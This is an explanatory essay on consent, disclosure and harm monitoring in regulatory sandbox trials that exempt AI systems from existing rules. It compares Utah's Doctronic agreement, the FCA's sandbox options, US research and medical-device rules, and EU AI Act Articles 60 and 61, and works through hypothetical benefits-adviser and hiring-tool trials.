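# Consent, Disclosure and Harm Monitoring in Public Trials of AI Systems Exempted from Existing Rules

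## What a testing exemption is, and what the people tested might be owed

A testing exemption is a temporary, conditional release from a legal rule that lets a company try a product on real people. Such exemptions often come through a regulatory sandbox, a government programme that admits selected companies for a limited time and supervises their trials. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), traces the first sandbox to British financial regulation in 2016 and lists transport, energy, telecommunications and health among the sectors that have adopted sandboxes since. Many sandboxes now admit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In these trials, a company tests an AI system on people while the state has suspended part of the law that would normally govern the system. Regulators, lawyers and ethicists disagree about what, if anything, the people tested are owed as a result.

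A patient in Utah who needs more of a medicine for a long-standing condition can ask an AI system to renew the prescription through the website of Doctronic, a health technology company. The system checks the request and may authorise a pharmacist to supply another 30, 60 or 90 days' worth. Utah law reserves that decision for licensed professionals, and a company that handed it to software would ordinarily risk action by the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The Division has promised not to act against Doctronic for this one task. The promise is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all three parties signed in October 2025. Deseret News (2026) reported the public announcement the following January.

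### Three ways to lift a rule

An exemption can take the form of a waiver, a modified rule or a promise not to enforce. The Doctronic agreement contains all three.

A waiver stops a rule from applying to the operator, the company or body that runs the trial. For example, Utah's telehealth statute requires providers to make medical records available to each patient, and the agreement frees Doctronic's AI system from that duty. A regulator's power to waive rules may be limited. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom, described its limits in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the report that led to the British scheme. It could waive a rule only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and only if the waiver did not harm the FCA's objectives. It could not waive rules that came from EU law.

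A modified rule still applies, but the operator can satisfy it in another way. Several of Doctronic's telehealth duties work like this. The state treats the AI system as compliant as long as it follows the workflow and escalation steps in the company's proposal. A modification can also soften the penalty without changing the duty. ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers, was given 30 days to correct the problem if it held conversations that require a therapist's licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

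Non-enforcement leaves the rule unchanged, but the authority undertakes not to punish a breach. Authorities differ considerably in how much they concede. The FCA proposed to issue its "no enforcement action letters" only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke no rule, so a letter mainly gave a firm some certainty. Utah's promise goes further because it covers conduct that the state's licensing statute defines as unlawful.

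The legal form of an exemption can affect an injured customer. The FCA warned that both waivers and no-enforcement letters might hamper civil claims for breach of statutory duty. Under a waiver, the duty no longer applies to the company, so the company can hardly breach it. The UK's compensation scheme for customers of failed firms would then pay only if the firm had also broken the general law, for example through negligence or misrepresentation.

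### What stays in force

On paper, a company remains subject to every legal requirement that its agreement does not expressly waive or modify, under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). The Doctronic agreement states that privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure law continue to apply, and that injured users and third parties keep their legal remedies. Criminal law and medical malpractice law also continue to apply, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and companies in the programme must either insure themselves against AI-related clinical harm or show that they can bear the cost. The state accepts no responsibility for losses.

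South Korea limits exemptions in much the same way. In the column *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (roughly, "AI should advance towards innovation while verifying safety"), the patent attorney Kwon (2026) described a Korean exemption as a conditional permit to experiment, not a certificate of immunity. It covers only the rules named in the permit, and liability for damages still applies.

These assurances are valuable, but they protect patients mostly after they are harmed. A lawsuit requires an injury, a claimant who has noticed it and proof of what caused it. A licensing rule works earlier, by keeping unqualified providers away from patients. So patients who keep their full right to sue may still lose some protection when the state stops enforcing the licensing rule. The debate over consent and notice is largely about what, if anything, should replace it.

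### From application to exit

The sequence the FCA set out in 2015 is still a fair guide to how a sandbox runs. A firm submits a testing proposal and shows that it meets the entry criteria. The firm and the regulator then agree on the form of relief, the limits of the test, the measures of success, the reporting duties and the safeguards for customers. The firm runs the test under supervision and submits a final report. After the regulator has reviewed the report, the firm decides whether to offer the product outside the sandbox.

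Utah sets out these steps by statute. An applicant must show technical competence, sufficient money, a plan to monitor and minimise risks, and a trial whose scale suits the danger. It must also show that the technology offers substantial potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh identified risks". Officials weigh the benefits against the risks, and the consumers who would bear those risks have no formal part in this. The office that runs the programme can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs, and clinicians from outside the office review medical proposals. The agreement must specify the limits on use, the safeguards, any disclosures to consumers and the reporting requirements.

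A first term lasts no more than 12 months, and a 2026 amendment to the act lets the office grant up to two one-year extensions. Doctronic files monthly reports during the trial, and the office must by law carry out regular audits. The office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the old rule applies again. European governments are moving towards similar terms. On 4 December 2026 the EU member states agreed common principles for sandboxes, including procedures for suspending or ending experiments that fail or could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a non-binding recommendation.

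The results of a trial can persuade lawmakers to change the suspended rule. In August 2026 the Korean parliament amended the country's data protection act so that AI developers may, on strict conditions, use certain personal data that they could previously use only inside a sandbox. Kwon would judge the whole system by whether trials produce evidence good enough to write the next rule. Utah's office similarly gives gathering evidence as its main reason for making these agreements. This makes sandboxes similar to research on human beings, a field with older and much stricter practices.

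### Informed consent and its substitutes

Informed consent is the central one of those habits. People give it when they agree to take part voluntarily and in advance, are capable of making that decision, understand the purpose, risks and alternatives, and can later withdraw their agreement. Any of these five conditions can fail even when the other four are met.

*Information* is what the operator must supply. The patient in Utah would need to be told that the state is testing whether software can safely renew prescriptions, that the software might miss a reason to stop the medicine, and that the patient can ask a doctor instead. *Understanding* is what the patient must take in. Someone who scrolls past an accurate notice in two seconds has not understood it. *Voluntariness* means freedom from pressure, and it depends partly on what else is available. Doctronic's proposal describes rural counties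 in Utah that have no primary care provider, and a patient there with two tablets left has less of a choice than one who lives next door to a clinic. The same shortage is also the company's best argument for running the trial. *Capacity* is the ability to make the decision in question, which a small child or an unconscious patient lacks. *Withdrawal* is the right to stop without penalty. In a prescription trial, this right is easy to honour before the pharmacist hands over the medicine but of limited use once the patient has taken it.

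Disclosure means telling people a fact about the system or the trial. It supplies the first of these parts, and sometimes only some of it. Before Doctronic's system handles a renewal, the company must tell the user its name and contact details, that the user is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share the user's data, and how to complain to the state. None of these disclosures covers the suspended licensing rule, the medical risks or the alternatives, though the protocol attached to the agreement governs other steps of the encounter. Korean operators, by contrast, must tell users that the product has an exemption and how long the exemption lasts.

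The Utah patient must also acknowledge the notice before continuing. The click is evidence that the notice appeared on the screen, but not that the patient read or understood it. The patient is also only acknowledging receipt, which is less than agreeing to be part of a trial. Accepting terms of service, by contrast, forms a contract that can bind people who never opened the document. Companies often use these contracts to limit what customers can claim from them. Utah restricts this by forbidding companies in its sandbox to disclaim liability broadly for medical harm.

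In medical research, an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve a study on people before it starts, and it can refuse one that willing volunteers would have joined. Under US rules, the board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations, and meets further conditions. Doctronic made a related argument to the state, proposing that a routine refill is "a lower risk patient encounter" and so deserves lighter scrutiny. In its case, a state office and a licensing agency judged the claim.

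All of this assumes that there is somebody to ask. A trial can affect not only the people who use an AI system directly but also bystanders who never chose to use it. Kwon gives three Korean examples from 2026. One trial collects video in trauma rooms, where many patients arrive unconscious, and seeks their consent afterwards. Another lets delivery robots use unblurred footage of the streets they travel, and a third checks callers' voices for signs of fraud. Kwon observes that each trial has a plain public benefit, but that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to join a sandbox.

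### The FCA's four options

The FCA was one of the first regulators to run a sandbox, and its 2015 report, written before the sandbox opened, compared four ways of protecting the customers on whom firms would test their products.

One option was informed consent "as in clinical trials", under which firms could test only on customers who had agreed to take part after being told about the potential risks and the compensation available. The FCA thought this would suit only sophisticated customers, because others might not understand that their rights were limited. It also worried that the results could be skewed, because people who know they are in a test may behave differently. If cautious people decline to join, the firm learns only about customers who are more willing to take risks.

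The FCA could instead give test customers the same rights as other customers, including access to the financial ombudsman and the compensation scheme. Both already existed, and customers would bear no additional risk, but small firms would have to pay the fees. Another option was to make firms repay every loss, including investment losses, and prove in advance that they had the capital to do so. The FCA acknowledged that this would protect customers most, but objected that only large firms could afford it and that customers with nothing to lose would distort the test.

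The FCA preferred the remaining option, which was to decide case by case. Each firm would propose its own package of disclosure, protection and compensation, and the FCA would accept it or ask for more. The package could borrow from the other options. For a blockchain payment tool, the report suggested testing on sophisticated customers, with informed consent and daily monitoring. The FCA was also prepared to consider tests on customers who did not know they were being tested, if the safeguards were strong enough.

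The FCA's main reason was its legal duty to promote competition, since it wanted a sandbox that new and small firms could afford to enter. That is a respectable reason for a financial regulator, but it concerns what firms will accept and doesn't settle what customers are owed. The two complaints about consent also conflict, because the risk that customers might not understand a test is a reason to protect them better, while the risk that their awareness would spoil the data is a reason to tell them less. The comparison with clinical trials was always loose, because the FCA's version of consent came with reduced rights and involved no ethics board.

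The case-by-case method produced some sensible improvised safeguards. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* describes a firm automating financial advice from start to finish. Its customers received their reports automatically, with a warning not to act on them until a second notification arrived. Full compensation also remained a condition that the FCA might impose on a particular firm. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, applicants might have to promise to restore customers to their original position if a test went wrong.

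### Four positions

The FCA was dealing with money, which a firm can pay back. The same question now arises over medicines, therapy and vehicles, and there are four competing answers. The strictest is that nobody should be part of an exempted trial without giving full informed consent, a standard that European law already applies to some real-world tests of high-risk AI. A less demanding answer is that operators should tell people plainly that they are dealing with an AI system on trial, and leave them free to use an ordinary service instead. A third is that a public body should give approval on behalf of bystanders, because no operator could ask them one by one. The fourth is that operators have no special duty, because companies try out new products on their customers every day and the ordinary law of safety, fraud and negligence already applies.

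## The case for full informed consent, on the model of medical research

The argument for full consent has two premises. The first is that an exempted trial exposes people to a product of unproven safety, partly so that others can learn from the results. The second is that nobody may use people this way without their agreement. If both are true, the operator must obtain informed consent before exposing anyone to the product, and neither a notice nor a right to sue afterwards is an adequate substitute.

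How far the first premise holds depends on which rule the state has lifted. Utah has stopped enforcing a licensing rule against Doctronic that is meant to keep patients safe. It has also released the company from the duty to make medical records available, but that probably adds little danger. The point about learning is easier to establish, because governments give learning as a reason for granting exemptions.

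The second premise is the moral claim that a large benefit to strangers doesn't entitle anyone to make a person bear a risk without that person's consent. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment because everything else has failed is taking a chance with the patient, but for the patient's sake. If the doctor also wants data, the two aims can conflict, since the study may need another fifty cases after the doctor has begun to doubt the treatment. Patients who know about the study can ask questions or leave. If they don't know, they are bearing a risk for other people's benefit without having chosen to.

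### The complaint about test subjects

Critics of testing exemptions often state the first premise more bluntly. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI companies apply for waivers from any federal regulation that affects their products. Applications would be approved automatically if the agency concerned did not act within 90 days, and the director of the White House science office could overrule a refusal. Waivers would last for up to two years, with extensions possible for up to ten. In *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, a statement from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, J.B. Branch objected that the bill "treats Americans as test subjects".

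Utah's prescription pilot has drawn similar complaints. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the pilot, called the state "a testing ground" in *Paper*, a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release about the article. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the pilot an experiment and argued that the risks of generative AI "must be measured before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs".

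Branch wants Congress to reject the bill, and Bressman wants national standards of competence, comparable to a medical licence, that an AI system would have to meet before it treated patients. None of the critics is asking for consent forms, and signed forms wouldn't reassure someone who thinks a product is too dangerous to try on the public. But their complaint lends support to the case for consent. People who volunteer for drug trials are test subjects too, and hardly anyone objects to that, so much of what offends people about exempted trials must be that nobody asked the participants for consent.

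### From Nuremberg to Belmont

Medicine adopted its consent rules after a series of abuses. In 1946 and 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors and officials for experiments on concentration camp prisoners, many of whom died. The judges set out ten conditions for a legitimate experiment, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must also be free to leave, and the scientist must be ready to stop if the experiment looks likely to injure, disable or kill.

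The code had little effect on research in the United States. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe how the disease progressed untreated. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study ended only after journalists exposed it. Congress then set up a national commission, which published its conclusions in 1979 as the Belmont Report.

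The report rests on three principles. *Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are not. Informed consent follows from this principle. *Beneficence* means minimizing harm and maximizing benefit, so somebody has to weigh the risks of a study before it begins. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from its results, and it rules out choosing subjects because they are poor, easy to reach or unlikely to complain.

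Exempted AI trials differ greatly from the Tuskegee study, since officials approve them openly and users usually get something they want. The narrow parallel is that the Tuskegee researchers were public servants who thought the knowledge was worth having, and their confidence in its value did not protect the men they studied.

Applying the medical model to AI involves more than requiring consent. Under the principle of beneficence, an independent body should be able to stop an unreasonable trial even if every user would have agreed to it. The principle of justice raises a difficult question about trials in places like Utah's rural counties, where a shortage of doctors makes the software useful but also hard to refuse.

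### What a consenting user would have to know

The Belmont principles underlie the Common Rule, the US regulation that protects people in research that federal agencies fund or conduct. A company that pays for its own exempted trial will usually fall outside the rule, whether or not the trial legally counts as research, which is disputed. Supporters of full consent therefore treat the Common Rule as a standard to copy.

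An imagined case shows what copying the medical research model would involve. A state allows a company to offer an AI benefits adviser, which asks people about their income and household, tells them which public benefits they can claim and fills in the forms. State law normally reserves this work for accredited advisers, but the state has suspended that law for a year. A woman who has just lost her job asks the system whether she qualifies for food assistance. If it wrongly answers no, she may go without the money for months. If it wrongly answers yes, she may have to repay what she received and could be accused of fraud.

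The Common Rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists nine basic things that a researcher must explain to each subject. Applied to the benefits adviser, they might read as follows.

| What the rule requires | What the operator would tell the user |
|---|---|
| That the study is research, with its purpose, length, procedures and experimental parts | The state has suspended a rule for a year to find out whether software can give reliable benefits advice. The software's judgement of your eligibility is the experimental part. |
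| Foreseeable risks | A wrong answer could cost you months of payments or leave you with a debt. |
| Expected benefits, to the subject or to others | You get an answer at once, and the state learns whether to change the law. |
| Alternatives | An accredited adviser can do the same work. Here is where to find one, and how long the wait is. |
| Confidentiality | These people will see what you tell us about your income and household. |
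| Compensation for injury, if the risk is more than minimal | We will, or will not, make good any benefits you lose through our mistake. |
| Whom to contact | This person answers questions about the trial, and this one deals with harm. |
| That taking part is voluntary | You can refuse, or stop at any time, and your claim will not suffer. |
| Future use of personal data | We may, or may not, remove your name and reuse your answers in other studies. |

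Further items apply where relevant, such as extra costs and risks that nobody can yet foresee. One, which suits software particularly well, requires the researcher to promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect a subject's willingness to continue. If the company discovered in the third month that its adviser mishandles claims from self-employed people, it would have to warn those still using it.

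The rule also governs how researchers ask for consent. The explanation must use language that the subject understands, begin with the facts most likely to matter to the decision, and do more than list isolated facts. Subjects must have a chance to discuss the study and time to consider it, under little pressure. An operator who put all nine explanations in a page of small print above an "I agree" button would still break the rule. The form also may not ask subjects to give up legal rights or to release anyone from liability for negligence. The version of consent that the FCA considered in 2015, in which customers accepted limited rights, would probably have failed for that reason.

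The condition about pressure is the hardest of these for the benefits adviser to meet. If the next appointment with a human adviser is six weeks away and the rent is due on Friday, the woman can understand every word of the form and still have no real choice. The operator can't fix that by redrafting the form, but the state could by keeping a human adviser available at short notice throughout the trial.

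### When an ethics board may waive consent

Under the Common Rule, an ethics board may waive consent, or approve a shortened version, if it finds and documents that the study meets five conditions.

The research must involve no more than minimal risk. Whether the benefits adviser meets this condition would depend on its design. The risk may be no greater than that of asking a well-informed friend if an official checks each answer before the user acts on it, but a household without savings faces much more risk if a negative answer from the system is final.

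A waiver also requires that the researcher could not practicably carry out the study without it. A historian of disease who needs ten thousand old medical files, many of them belonging to people who have died or moved, can meet this condition. The operator of an AI benefits adviser will struggle to, because the system is already talking to every user and could ask for consent. The operator might share the FCA's worry that asking would skew the results. That is a real drawback, but the operator could still carry out the study with a somewhat skewed sample.

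If a study uses identifiable personal information, the researcher must also show that the study could not practicably proceed with the identities removed. The adviser needs names to file claims, but a team measuring the adviser's error rate could probably work from records without them.

The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Here it could, because a user who does not know that the adviser is being tested has less reason to get its answer checked before a deadline passes.

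Finally, where appropriate, the subjects must receive further relevant information afterwards. The company could write to everyone who used the adviser, report how often it was wrong and offer to recheck old cases. This would be worth doing even in a trial with full consent.

Under these conditions the benefits adviser would need consent, if only because asking is so easy. But the Common Rule also has a separate waiver for studies of public benefit and service programmes, including the procedures by which people obtain benefits. State or local officials must conduct the study or have the power to approve it, and the researcher must again show that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. Researchers do not have to show that the risk is minimal or that the waiver would leave people's rights and welfare unharmed, and they do not have to inform people later.

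This exception is sensible for some trials, because a government testing a new payment schedule may have to apply it to everyone in a district and would learn little if people could opt out. That reason hardly applies to an adviser that each person chooses to consult. Still, the exception is a problem for anyone who wants to adopt the Common Rule unchanged, because it weakens protection for people who depend on public benefits, some of whom would be hurt most by a mistake.

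### The closest precedent: the investigational device exemption

The Common Rule protects research subjects, but it does not release a product from any other law. The investigational device exemption (IDE), run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), protects subjects and also releases the product from some other rules. A company may need approval from the FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, before it can sell a new device, and the FDA may need evidence from patients before it can approve one. Sandbox regulators face a similar problem. An IDE lets the company supply the unapproved device for a study. *Investigational Device Exemptions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, then frees the device from premarket approval, registration, performance standards and most rules on manufacturing quality. Its stated purpose is to encourage useful inventions as far as public safety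 and ethical standards allow, and almost any sandbox statute could state the same purpose.

The company, called the sponsor, first classifies the risk. A *significant risk device* has the potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. Typical examples are implants, devices that support life, and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, if they carry that potential. Some tests are exempt from the scheme, including consumer preference tests that put nobody at risk and do not aim to establish whether a device is safe or effective.

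The sponsor of a significant risk device applies to the FDA with a report of all earlier studies, a protocol with an analysis showing that it is scientifically sound, an assessment of the risks, the proposed labels and the consent forms. A sponsor that intends to charge for the device must state the price and explain why this does not amount to a commercial sale. The study may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency gives notice sooner, according to *Research Involving Investigational Devices and HUDs*, West Virginia University's procedures for its researchers.

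For other devices, the sponsor explains to an ethics board why the risk is not significant, and if the board approves the study, the law treats the exemption as granted. The FDA can still demand a full application. The lower risk class therefore spares the company the federal paperwork, but does not by itself remove the need for ethics board review or the duty to obtain consent.

Consent follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*. Its list of what subjects must be told closely matches the Common Rule's, but adds that the FDA may inspect their records. Subjects normally sign and date a written form that the ethics board has approved, and they receive a copy.

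The device must carry a label with the word "CAUTION" and a statement that the law limits it to investigational use. The labelling must describe the relevant hazards and may not present the device as safe or effective for the purpose under study.

Further limits keep the study from turning into a product launch. The sponsor may not promote or test-market the device, and it may charge no more than it needs to recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling. Since it can neither advertise the device nor profit from it, the sponsor has little reason to keep the study going once the question is settled. It also may not drag the study out, and it must stop promptly if the data show that the device could not win approval. It must monitor the study and report harm.

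If a state ran the benefits adviser trial this way, the company would need an ethics board's approval as well as the state's. Users would see on the first screen that the adviser was experimental, and would sign a consent form before it answered any questions. The company could not advertise the service or make money from it during the trial. Many start-ups would find these commercial limits harder to accept than the consent form, since they often join a sandbox partly to gain early customers.

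The FDA used to be stricter than the Common Rule about waiving consent, allowing research without it only in narrow circumstances, chiefly emergencies and certain military operations. In December 2023 the agency added a waiver for minimal-risk studies, under the same five conditions as the Common Rule. The ethics board, not the sponsor, decides whether a study meets those conditions and whether to waive consent.

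### How the FDA treats AI health software

A good deal of health software never goes through an investigational device exemption (IDE). The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against low-risk software, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee* describes, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain tools that support clinicians' decisions from device regulation. Generative AI has so far developed largely outside the system. Bressman noted in April 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative model, and MedTech Dive reported several months later that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

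The FDA had also made no public comment on Doctronic by April, although Bressman argued that the company's system is a medical device under the agency's own guidance. If that is right, Utah's promise not to enforce its licensing law resolves only the state-law question. Gerke pointed out that an agreement under state law does not automatically make an unproven medical technology lawful under federal law.

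The FDA has begun to consider how to regulate generative AI. On 18 August it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026), which drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The discussion paper contains 26 questions on subjects including risk, competency-based review, monitoring after release, and AI agents, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) emphasised that the discussion paper does not change policy or set expectations for companies.

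Its most useful idea for the consent debate is to grade risk on two scales: how independently a device acts, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales while asking the agency to refine them, which suggests that business broadly likes the approach. The same scales could help an ethics board decide which exempted trials pose more than minimal risk. An AI benefits adviser would score low on independence if its answers went to a caseworker and high if it filed claims by itself, when the consequences of an error would be at least as serious.

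The FDA's pilot programme for digital health devices, TEMPO, began taking statements of interest in January 2026. The agency's chief of staff described it as a "regulatory sandbox", according to Davis (2025) in *ACCESS + TEMPO*. It works alongside ACCESS, an experiment in which Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, pays providers according to how much patients with chronic conditions improve. The conditions include diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. Providers in ACCESS may use both devices the FDA has authorised and devices against which it has chosen not to enforce its rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*.

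To take part, a manufacturer asks the FDA not to enforce specified rules. The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) gives as examples the requirements for premarket authorisation, the IDE rules, and the regulations on informed consent and ethics boards. The agency decides case by case and expects to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Participants must collect data on how their devices perform, share it with the FDA and eventually apply for authorisation. The programme's web page, the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, states that the ordinary rules still apply outside ACCESS. In July, the FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose monitoring company Dexcom, whose programme gives patients tailored guidance and AI insights.

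The FDA intends to select only devices for TEMPO that lack the potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare. The IDE rules use essentially the same test to separate their two classes of device. A study of a lower-risk device can skip the federal application, but it still needs an ethics board's approval, and it needs patients' consent unless the board finds that the study meets all five conditions for a waiver. In TEMPO the FDA can drop both the approval and consent requirements without any board having made that finding.

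The agency has a reasonable defence, because the devices accompany treatment that a clinician supervises, and a clinician who tries a new tool in ordinary care doesn't usually need a research consent form. But the manufacturers are gathering evidence for a later application, as sponsors do under an IDE.

*Beneficiary Notices*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, offers providers optional wording to tell patients who will use a TEMPO device that the device is part of an FDA pilot, that the FDA has not yet evaluated its effectiveness for this use, and that data about them may go to the FDA. The wording also covers the monthly cost and states that enrolment is voluntary.

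The wording does not, however, cover the device's risks, the alternatives or compensation for injury, which are among the nine explanations in the Common Rule. A patient can accept it by ticking a box in the terms and conditions, and cannot leave the provider until 90 days after enrolling, whereas a research subject may leave at any time. CMS warns providers that the wording is not comprehensive and does not replace any other consent that the law requires. But the FDA's consent rules are one of the main sources of such a requirement, and the FDA may have agreed not to enforce them for a particular device.

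### Bodily risk and the duty of care

A critic could accept the whole of the Belmont Report for medicine and still deny that it has much to do with AI services. On this view, medical research rules respond to two features of medicine. A new drug or implant can kill or maim, and no payment reverses that. Doctors also owe their patients loyalty, so the consent form has to warn patients that during the study the doctor is also working towards something else. A company with a budgeting app or a benefits adviser does not touch anyone's body. Its customers know that it is a business, and if it loses them money it can repay them. Hospital procedures would therefore burden small companies to prevent a kind of harm that their products cannot cause.

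This is the most serious objection to the medical model, but the first half of it misdescribes the rules. The Common Rule has always covered more than physical interventions. It has a special waiver for studies of public benefit programmes, which involve payments and paperwork, and that waiver would be pointless if such studies did not otherwise need consent. The IDE rules likewise refer to a subject's welfare as well as to health and safety. Financial harm is also not always reversible. A family that loses its home because a benefits claim went wrong in March is still worse off when the money arrives in September.

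The point about duty of care has an even better answer, which is that the rules exemptions suspend are often the ones that create such a duty. States license prescribers, therapists and advisers because clients can't easily judge the quality of the work and have to rely on the person doing it. When software takes over the task, clients still rely on the service in much the same way, but they may no longer have a licensed professional who answers to them. An operator can hardly ask the state to set aside a professional duty and then argue that it owes people less because it has no such duty. This argument is somewhat weaker for Doctronic, because Utah keeps malpractice law in force for it.

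So the case for the medical model is strong in trials where AI does the work of a licensed profession, or where a mistake could make people lose something they can't easily recover. The model fits badly elsewhere. Suppose a city obtains an exemption to test a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. The risk is trivial, but a board could not waive consent on that ground alone, because the city could practicably ask every user before the chat begins. Unless the trial fell into a category that the Common Rule exempts outright, as many surveys do, a board that applied the waiver conditions literally would have to require the full explanation before a user could ask about a permit. A consent rule for AI trials would need to let boards shorten the procedure when the stakes are this low, even where asking is easy.

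## Europe's rule that people must consent to real-world tests of high-risk AI

The European Union has written much of the consent model into its general law on AI, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act classes some systems as *high-risk*, including software that selects job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or helps the police, and AI that keeps products such as lifts safe. A developer must show that a high-risk system meets standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight before selling it. This may require evidence from real use, so the Act lets developers try a system on the public first. Such a real-world test does not count as putting the system on the market, and most of the high-risk duties do not yet apply to it. One condition of this testing exemption is that the people tested agree to take part.

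According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, in the Act's preamble, real-world tests should speed up the development of high-risk systems, but they need guarantees because they may affect individuals. The first guarantee it lists is informed consent.

### The conditions for a test

Article 60 governs tests outside a sandbox. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the provision, gives the original conditions in full. The company must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and get its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

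The US rules for investigational devices also let some studies begin if the regulator does not respond within 30 days, but an ethics board must approve those studies first. Article 60 does not create an ethics board, though it leaves in force any ethical review that other laws require. If the authority is short of staff, a test could begin before anyone outside the company has examined the plan.

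The company must also register the test in an EU database under a unique number. Tests in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. A test may last only as long as its purpose requires, up to six months. The company does not need permission to extend it once, for up to six more months, but it must notify the authority and explain why.

People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability must be "appropriately protected", which the article does not define. It does not list poverty, unemployment or insecure immigration status, although all three make it harder to refuse. Qualified staff with the authority to intervene must oversee the test, both at the developer and at any organisation using the system in the test. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.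 Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and the developer must report serious incidents and remains liable for damage.

### What people must be told

Article 61 governs consent. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* reproduces it, the company must give each person concise and understandable information about:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience that taking part may cause;
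- the conditions of the test, including how long the person will be involved;
- the person's rights, including the right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any detriment;
- how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's registration number, and whom to contact for more information.

A person must freely agree to take part before the test begins. The company must date and document the agreement and give the person a copy. Someone who withdraws may demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal does not undo what the company has already done. This consent is separate from any consent the company needs under data protection law.

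Article 61's list of five items is shorter than the Common Rule's nine. It leaves out risks, alternatives and compensation for injury, and its word "inconvenience" understates the loss of a job or a benefit. The Act's definition of informed consent partly fills the gap, because it requires that people know everything about the test that is relevant to their decision. A careful company would therefore explain the risks, but a less careful one could cover the five items in a form that never mentions them. Article 61 is better suited to software than the Common Rule in one respect, because it requires an explanation of how to ask for a result to be undone.

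### A hiring tool tested on real applicants

Suppose a developer has built a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The developer wants to test it at a supermarket chain that has 400 applicants for 20 store manager posts. The authority approves the plan, and the developer and the chain sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities. Each applicant then sees a page with the Article 61 information and a request for consent.

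One applicant has been out of work for five months. The page promises that refusing will not count against her, but she has no way to check this, and she worries that a refusal will make her look difficult just as the chain decides whether to hire her. If the chain did hold it against her, she would struggle to prove it, because the chain will reject 380 people anyway and can easily find another reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises the same problem and warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power between the parties.

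Whether the applicant consents freely depends largely on how the developer sets up the test. If the employer's recruiters can see who refused, her consent means very little. She has much less to fear if the developer collects the answers, keeps them from the recruiters and guarantees that a person will assess her application just as quickly if she refuses. It is hard to see how consent could be "freely given" without these arrangements, though Article 61 does not spell them out. The authority could require them before approving the plan.

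Reversing a rejection is harder still. Suppose the tool ranks the applicant 212th and the recruiters interview the top 40. If she objects before the interviews, a recruiter can read her application and ignore the ranking. If she objects after the chain has filled all 20 posts, the chain could reverse the rejection only by creating another post or dismissing somebody. To make reversal effective, the chain would have to keep some posts open or delay its rejections until a person had checked them. The applicant would also need a reason to object. The company must tell her how to request a reversal, but the list does not require it to tell her how the tool ranked her.

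Using her right to have her data deleted can also hurt her. If she suspects that the tool marks down women, the record of her ranking may be her best evidence, so she should get a copy before asking the company to erase it.

A *shadow test* avoids most of these problems. The recruiters choose managers as usual, without seeing the rankings, and the developer later compares their choices with the tool's. The tool then affects nobody's chances, so there is nothing to reverse and little reason to fear refusing. But a shadow test cannot show how recruiters behave when they see the rankings. They might trust a bad ranking too much, which is one of the main dangers of such a tool.

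When a test affects decisions, consent also fails to protect the people who refuse. An applicant who opts out still competes with those who opted in, and may lose the job to somebody the tool has overrated. The Act defines a *subject* of testing as a person "who participates" in it, so Articles 60 and 61 give the applicant who opted out no right to an explanation or a reversal of the decision.

### The exception for law enforcement

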